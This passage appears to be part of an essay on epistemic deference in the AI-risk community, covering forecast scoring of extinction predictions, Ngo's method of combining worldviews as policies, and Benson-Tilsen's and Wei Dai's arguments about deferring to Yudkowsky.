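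People can check a prediction of extinction only if it fails, as with Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast. Anyone scoring the tournament in 2100 will therefore give the best score to whoever gave extinction the lowest probability. The simple rule that predicts no change would have a perfect record on extinction until extinction happened.

Survival can still count against an extreme forecast, as in the story of the two captives and the supposed bomb. If one person says 99% and another says 1%, survival to 2100 is 99 times as probable on the second view. But it hardly separates lower estimates. Between the tournament's superforecasters and its domain experts, the likelihood ratio would be

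(1 − 0.0038) / (1 − 0.03) ≈ 1.03

so by 2100 we would have learned almost nothing about which group was right. Even the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 study, at 0.12% and 20%, would be separated by a ratio of only 1.25.

A forecaster's 3% predictions of rain can be tested on hundreds of days, but a forecast of human extinction by 2100 can be tested only once. If a hundred planets like ours faced the same danger and all were still inhabited in 2100, that result would favour the superforecasters' figure by about 14 to 1. Careful scoring cannot make up for having only one planet to observe.

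Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose reciprocal scoring as a substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes. The organiser randomly divides accurate forecasters into separate teams and asks each team to predict the other's median answer. Teams can learn within days how well they did, even on a question about 2100. If everyone expects the other team to think hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same. Karger and his colleagues call such measures imperfect and recommend trusting them only where they prove useful, for instance by predicting events that can be checked.

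In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk from every cause. This is some evidence for the lower estimates, but superforecasters' advantage in this task came mainly from predicting one another. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasting together for years, so they may know what their friends think, and a group can predict its own median accurately even when its members share a mistake.

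The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. If he does, that favours the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it favours the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. The institute will also be able to check whether the people who did best on the first 38 questions do best again. This would directly test whether accuracy carries over from two or three years to eight, though only for questions that someone will be alive to resolve.

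## Deferring to ideas and advice instead of probabilities

Nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction, but researchers also offer ideas about what could go wrong and advice about what to do. Richard Ngo thought these were the main things to defer to people on, and that Garfinkel had judged Yudkowsky on the wrong skill. He downvoted Garfinkel's post, although he agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident and that a number of people rely on him too heavily.

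Ngo argued that a few people produce most of the good new ideas about AI risk. This is hard to see in hindsight, because an argument looks obvious once somebody has written it down, and we forget how badly we would have done at inventing it. If developing new ideas leads to a mixed record, then scoring people's credences rewards those who say little, as well as those who report all-things-considered credences.

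Suppose Mia proposes ten dangers that nobody else has thought of and gives each a 50% chance of being real. Sam proposes none, but after reading her list he gives each a 20% chance. Two of the ten turn out to be real. Mia's average Brier score is 0.25, and Sam's is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, which is better. But without Mia, Sam would have had nothing to forecast, and a reader who listens only to the person with the better score may miss her next idea.

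Garfinkel distinguished between having innovative ideas and having reliable credences, so on his view the reader should take the list from Mia and the probabilities from Sam. He thought effective altruists had mostly stopped asking whether to take AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was closer to 5% or 99%.

Rohin Shah thought that people need different things depending on their job. A researcher looking for something new to work on mostly needs ideas, while a funder deciding whether to move nearly all the money for preventing pandemics to AI needs numbers. Ngo agreed that people with decisions to make have to defer to somebody, but thought the exact credences shouldn't affect what they do very much.

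### Averaging one claim at a time

Ngo (2022) set out a fuller alternative in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, less than a month after Garfinkel's post. He uses "worldview" to mean any set of opinions that we can work out without consulting another set, such as an ideology, a scientific theory or one person's outlook. The usual way to defer, which he calls the epistemic approach, is to judge each worldview's accuracy from its track record, average the worldviews' credences in each claim, and use the averages to make decisions.

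His first example is a student thinking of applying to MIT. One adviser thinks she will probably get in but regret going. Another thinks she has almost no chance of getting in but would be happy there. Suppose the first gives her a 90% chance of getting in and a 10% chance of being happy if she goes, and the second gives 10% and 90%. Both then think there is a 9% chance that she gets in and is happy. If she averages their answers to each question separately, she gets 50% for each, and multiplying those gives 25%, nearly three times what either adviser believes.

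The same thing can happen with AI risk. Anna thought powerful AI was 20% likely to be built and, if built, had a 2% chance of killing everyone. Ben's estimates were 80% and 0.5%, so both put the risk of extinction at 0.4%. Averaging their estimates for each part and then multiplying gives 50% × 1.25%, or about 0.6%. A reader can avoid this mistake by averaging only the final answers.

Ngo considered that remedy but thought people rarely use it. Making a decision would also require averaging the expected value of each option across worldviews, which is difficult. The best option may be changing the culture under one worldview and technical research under another, with no common unit for comparing the results. Worldviews may also differ on what is valuable. If we multiply the value one person assigns to every outcome by 1,000, her own choices stay the same, but her opinion counts a thousand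 times as much in the average, so a worldview with enormous stakes can end up determining every decision.

Accurate worldviews can also give poor advice. Ngo points out that someone who never believes extreme claims will usually be right, but extreme claims are the ones most likely to lead to extreme opportunities. If 99 of 100 alarming claims are false, this person is right 99% of the time but misses the true one, which is the only one that matters. Conversely, principles can be good to live by without predicting much.

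### Giving each worldview a share of the plan

Ngo's alternative is to have each worldview produce a policy, meaning an overall plan for how to act, and to combine the plans instead of the credences. It has three steps:

1. estimate from its record how useful each worldview's advice is;
2. find out which decisions each worldview cares most about;
3. combine the advice into one plan, in which a worldview has more say if its advice has been useful and if it cares a lot about the decision.

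He compares this to a parliament in which each worldview gets votes based on its weight and can use them on the decisions that matter most under that worldview. Both advisers would tell the student not to put much effort into her application, so any sensible compromise between their views would lead to the same advice.

In the thread under Garfinkel's post, Ngo had described how this might work for AI risk. Yudkowsky's priorities wouldn't receive all the money for preventing pandemics, but his worldview would be taught for part of the time in courses for newcomers, at least to the most promising newcomers. The negotiation between worldviews has to cover the whole plan, because separate votes on each question can produce decisions that don't fit together. Voting on the questions in sequence and requiring each result to fit the earlier ones would make the outcome depend too much on the order.

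Ngo admitted that nobody knows how to run such negotiations in general, and that the problem may have no solution. He found it ironic that working out how much to defer to Yudkowsky seemed to require a theory of ideal cooperation, since he would probably trust Yudkowsky most on that subject. The method may also require the work it was meant to avoid, because a reader who understood the worldviews well enough to negotiate well between them could probably merge them into one.

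Ngo answers that people find fair compromise natural even when they can't write down a procedure for it. If two worldviews disagree about spending, a reader can split the budget equally between them. The money for each worldview would go first to what matters most under it, so half the budget should do much more than half the good.

Splitting a budget works less well when the two sides want opposite things, because spending half on speeding something up and half on slowing it down could achieve nothing. Another commenter in the thread said such conflicts were common in AI alignment, where people push on the same variable in opposite directions with high stakes on both sides. Ngo replied that if the expected benefits and harms of pushing on something are within a factor of two, altruists in alignment should find something better to do. That is good advice for a researcher with many options,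 but a government may have to decide anyway.

### Decisions that differ a thousandfold

Ngo based his claim that exact credences matter little partly on a calculation about a possibility Shah had raised, an organisation to help Yudkowsky with his health and with managing projects. Ngo argued that the organisation's value depends mainly on whether Yudkowsky's main claims are right. He calculated that giving a recalibrated Yudkowsky 30% of the weight raises the credence in those claims from 10% to about 20%, which would only double the organisation's value.

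Shah thought this was a crazy way to compare projects. Suppose one person is 70% sure that giving children deworming pills is better than giving families cash, and another is 50% sure. Nobody would conclude that the two can disagree about the value of deworming by only a factor of 1.4. Shah compared the value of actions instead, using his own guesses at what Yudkowsky believes:

| Question | Yudkowsky's view, as Shah guessed it | Shah's view | Difference |
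|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI leaves us alive, so that preventing extinction by a pandemic matters | 0.01% | Over 50% | Over 5,000-fold |
| Chance that a typical set of alignment papers helps a newcomer become an effective researcher | Under 1% | Over 50% | Over 50-fold |
| Importance of helping Yudkowsky with health and project management, compared with all other alignment work | 1,000 times as great | 10 to 100 times smaller | 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold |

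The guesses are shaky. Shah had heard the figures behind the first and last rows second-hand, and Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed to be so much more valuable than the rest of the field. Someone else guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate of doom was around 95%, and that 99.99% was his estimate "without miracles", which assumes that none of his claims is too pessimistic. At 95%, the difference in the first row falls to about tenfold.

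Large disagreements between two people also don't always make a large difference to a reader who averages their estimates. If she gives Yudkowsky 10% of the weight and Shah the rest, she puts the chance that pandemic work matters at 45%. Although their estimates differ by a factor of thousands, raising Yudkowsky's weight to 50% only lowers hers to 25%.

The last row shows the opposite effect. With only 10% of the weight on Yudkowsky's supposed view, the project to help him is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 100 times as important as all other alignment work. A reader who thought he was 90% likely to be wrong would still have to put it ahead of everything else. Ngo warned about this kind of domination, and it is a good reason to prefer Ngo's method here. With that method, the reader gives Yudkowsky's worldview a tenth of her resources and follows its advice on how to use them.

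Shah came to accept this as a reasonable way to defer, and agreed that most of his calculations don't apply to it. But the reader still has to choose the weights. Lowering someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the reader's resources elsewhere, and Garfinkel argued for this kind of change in his post. Ngo replied that worldviews trade influence, so a change in weight should do little harm to the others. Shah answered that trading stops them from working against each other but doesn't create more money or time.

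Ngo also thought that doubling a worldview's share from 10% to 20% would barely affect alignment, because in 2022 funders didn't know how to use more money. Shah pointed out that people are a resource too. If a movement that sends 10% of its newcomers to MIRI's fellowships starts sending 20%, twice as many people will end up doing MIRI's kind of research. Shah's argument is stronger. Ngo's method prevents a single extreme estimate from dominating, but the reader still needs evidence about whom to trust. Ngo first gave Yudkowsky's worldview a 10% chance of being right, then changed his estimate to 15–20%.

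### Judging past advice

Ngo would decide how much weight to give each person by asking how well their past advice would have worked out for someone in the reader's position. He imagines a Ray Kurzweil who correctly foresees that computing power will drive AI progress, but only because he thinks the future is predetermined and nobody can change it. This Kurzweil would make excellent forecasts but have no idea what anyone should do.

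By this standard, moderate overconfidence may hardly matter. Someone who gives a technology a 90% chance of arriving within ten years and someone who gives it 50% will probably both recommend preparing for it. This argument weakens as estimates become more extreme. Someone almost certain that AI will kill everyone has little reason to work on pandemics, while someone who puts the chance at 50% still has plenty of reason to work on them.

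Shah agreed that past advice would be the best guide if we could judge it, but thought we usually can't. He gave rough marks out of ten to three kinds of evidence, and Ngo replied with some of his own:

| Evidence about an expert | How easy to judge (Shah) | How well it predicts future impact (Shah) | How well it predicts future impact (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of beliefs | 5 | 3 | 2 for calibration, 3 for being right about the direction |
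| Coherence of the worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Results of past advice | 1 | 7 | No mark |

These numbers are impressions, but they show where the two men differ. Ngo valued coherence because the highest achievers often have strong, consistent views, and because events more easily reveal when a consistent view is wrong. Shah thought that nearly every expert worth considering is coherent, and that many popular science books are coherent and wrong. To him, judging beliefs meant looking at how reasonable they were, given what other people thought at the time. He did not want anyone to choose experts by Brier score.

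Advice is hard to judge because we rarely see what would have happened without it. Ngo notes that someone may give advice on a dozen subjects while we act on only one of them. But a dozen predictions can all turn out right or wrong whether or not anyone listens.

Even Yudkowsky's most influential advice, to start working on alignment early, is hard to assess. Ngo considered it clearly good. Shah thought it had probably done more good than harm, but he had heard machine learning researchers dismiss the subject as crazy stuff from Yudkowsky. He also thought that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and talks by the computer scientist Stuart Russell might have drawn people into the field without Yudkowsky. And he thought Yudkowsky's forceful style might have led some of the people who joined to work on the wrong problems.

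Judging advice would also change how much the nanotechnology forecast counts against Yudkowsky. Garfinkel treated the forecast mainly as a sign of overconfidence. But it also led Yudkowsky to want superintelligence as soon as possible, and he later condemned his early plans because they ignored alignment. Judged as advice, this was a worse mistake than getting a date wrong. His later advice to study alignment looks much better, so a reader using Ngo's standard would have to decide whether his early or later advice better reflects his judgment now.

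In practice, Ngo expects people to keep judging forecasts, because they are what we have. He wants people to remember that accuracy is a proxy for good advice, and to give more credit for a new claim that was roughly right than for a precise probability.

A critic on LessWrong thought that Ngo's approach was a step in the wrong direction, because it treats each worldview as a source of advice without examining the claims inside it. Most worldviews include definite claims about a few things and little about the rest. Yudkowsky might have no firm view on several features of future AI, but insist that no combination of them makes alignment easy. A reader can examine that claim on its own. Ngo replied that other researchers insist that such a combination does exist, so the reader will soon have two contradictory claims. The critic thought the reader should then admit that one of them is wrong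 and that she doesn't yet know which. This is more honest than averaging them, but a funder with a deadline still wouldn't know what to do.

### When many people follow one

Ngo and Shah mostly discussed what one reader should do. But a choice that is sensible for each reader can do harm when many readers make it. In *Dangers of deference* (September 2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen warns that groups in which many people defer will hold mistakenly similar beliefs, act in similar ways and leave many worthwhile possibilities unexplored.

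Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *The problem of graceful deference*, applies this to Yudkowsky, whom he calls "the best strategic thinker" on existential risk from AGI. He nonetheless believes that people who followed Yudkowsky put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build AGI. He describes this as a failure spread across many people, including himself. When people asked him in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, he gave a technical justification. He now wishes he had said that his main reasons were that Yudkowsky worked on it, that it seemed interesting and that he himself knew some mathematics.

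Following the best thinker can be right for each person but risky for the group. Suppose 100 researchers must choose between two approaches, only one of which can work. The best thinker picks the right one 80% of the time, and anyone else deciding alone does so 60% of the time.

| Who decides | Average number on the right approach | Number on it when the leader is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 follow the leader | 80 | 0 |
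| 70 follow, 30 decide alone | 74 | About 18 |
| All 100 decide alone | 60 | About 60 |

Each researcher is more likely to choose the approach that could succeed if she defers, but if all of them defer, there is a 20% chance that nobody works on it. If 30 researchers decide for themselves, six fewer of them work on that approach on average, but it is very unlikely that nobody does. This assumes that their mistakes are independent, which is less likely if they have all read the same essays.

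Benson-Tilsen lists several other dangers. A borrowed opinion comes without the reasons behind it, so the borrower can't tell how new evidence should change it. People who are going to defer anyway also have less reason to look for evidence. They may infer a leader's beliefs from the leader's actions, and so adopt beliefs the leader never held or only pretended to hold for public relations. These problems get worse when people choose whom to follow by who already has followers. Benson-Tilsen recommends giving substantial weight, as in a parliament, to what we can see for ourselves.

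One commenter thought he was too negative, because delegating beliefs saves a lot of effort and probably makes them more accurate, as long as we delegate to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. That advice would have been little help to somebody worried about AI in 2005, when hardly any mainstream thinkers had considered the subject.

### Whether Yudkowsky was the best strategist

The strongest objections to Benson-Tilsen's ranking came from Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these discussions who has also worked on decision theory. In the comments on *The problem of graceful deference*, he listed five strategic mistakes that he attributed to Yudkowsky:

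- trying to win by building safe AI first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to build AI too;
- believing that a small team could win that race while also bearing the extra burden of making its AI safe;
- expecting faster progress on hard problems than was realistic, including decision theory, which is still far from solved about 16 years later;
- writing so confidently that others deferred to him too much, and not explicitly discouraging them;
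- concentrating on takeover by misaligned AI and neglecting other ways in which AI could lead to disaster.

Dai said that these had seemed obvious mistakes at the time and that he had written against them, which partly answers the objection that he is judging in hindsight. His second point also fits the evidence that large companies, not small teams, build the leading systems. His fourth point is harder to accept as he put it, because Garfinkel, who is critical of Yudkowsky's record, said that Yudkowsky had often warned people against deferring too much. Perhaps Yudkowsky's readers remembered his confident tone better than his warnings.

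Dai also thought that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the strategic background, but that people had been wrong to defer to him on which strategy to choose. Benson-Tilsen replied that skill at explaining the background is strong evidence of skill at choosing a strategy. He added that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to make persuasion possible, by building the community that now worries about AI. But a person can analyse a problem well and still choose the wrong plan, and that community grew partly around a technical plan that Benson-Tilsen himself thinks received too much effort.

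Another commenter doubted that the community had made the world safer, because one of its main effects seemed to be drawing talented young people into building AI. Benson-Tilsen asked who had predicted this in 2006 or 2010. The commenter thought somebody could have predicted it, since people on the forum had already seen that calling an idea dangerous can make it exciting, but admitted not having foreseen it. If nobody else foresaw it, Yudkowsky could have made a serious mistake and still been the best strategist available.

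Other readers proposed Russell, Yoshua Bengio or the United Nations envoy Amandeep Singh Gill as better strategists, mostly because of their influence on policy. One reader objected that Gill seemed deeply confused about AGI. The disagreement was partly about what "strategist" means, since getting governments to act is a different skill from working out what they should do.

Dai first thought Benson-Tilsen was defending deference to Yudkowsky, and asked why people planning a career in AI safety hadn't become experts on these strategic questions first. Benson-Tilsen replied that each question could take a whole career, and that he had been very young when he started. He also said Dai had misread his point, which was that deferring had done great harm even though people had picked the best person to defer to. If Dai is right about the ranking, the harm is less surprising, and choosing a better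 leader might have prevented some of it. But even a better leader would sometimes be wrong, and everyone who deferred to them would then make the same mistake.

### Saying whose view it is

Benson-Tilsen doesn't think people can stop deferring, so he asks them to say when they do it. He suspects that the consensus that AGI will arrive within ten years is weaker than it looks. If people said they believed it mainly because Alice or Bob did, he could criticise Alice's or Bob's reasons instead of arguing with an undefined group.

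Such labels would also help newcomers with Goldman's problem of followers, whose agreement adds no evidence. A newcomer who hears ten people state a claim with equal conviction can't tell how many are followers unless each person says where they got the claim.

In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) suggests, among other habits, separating what we have worked out ourselves from what we are passing on. For example, someone might say that the experts whose writing makes sense to her think alignment is hard, but that she hasn't tried it herself. A person who changes a probability after hearing other people's should also report the original. Scorers could then compare people's personal credences with each other, which would remove one of Ngo's complaints about scoring.

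A person who defers to Carol about AI can also ask critics to show that Carol is wrong, instead of inventing her own defence of Carol's view. The person deferring should also say what would make her stop trusting Carol, such as fake credentials, visible errors that matter to Carol's case, or a history of plausible arguments that later turned out to be wrong. Even if a track record can't determine exactly how much weight to give someone's views, it gives people who can't follow the argument some way to notice that they should stop deferring.

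One commenter worried that people could just name a source instead of defending their beliefs, and thought it healthier to offer the best argument and see whether it holds up. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people should both name their sources and give their best arguments where they can. The cause of a belief often differs from the best argument for it, as it did in his own work on decision theory.

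A commenter on *Dangers of deference* proposed that people doing original research should defer mainly about what is worth investigating. When someone they trust holds a surprising view, they should investigate it rather than adjust their beliefs to match it. This is close to Ngo's advice to defer on which ideas to take seriously, and it would let Yudkowsky influence what researchers study without determining what they conclude. Funders can't always follow this approach, because a deadline may force them to decide before the research is finished.

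Benson-Tilsen spent years mentoring newcomers to AI safety and told dozens of them to stop trying so hard to defer. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, he recalls that they went round workshops asking established researchers what was important, and that he could never get them to see that they were collecting a consensus to defer to. He also describes an incentive problem that he hasn't solved. Checking a leader's claims often takes more work than it is worth to any one follower, although the whole group would benefit if one of them did it.
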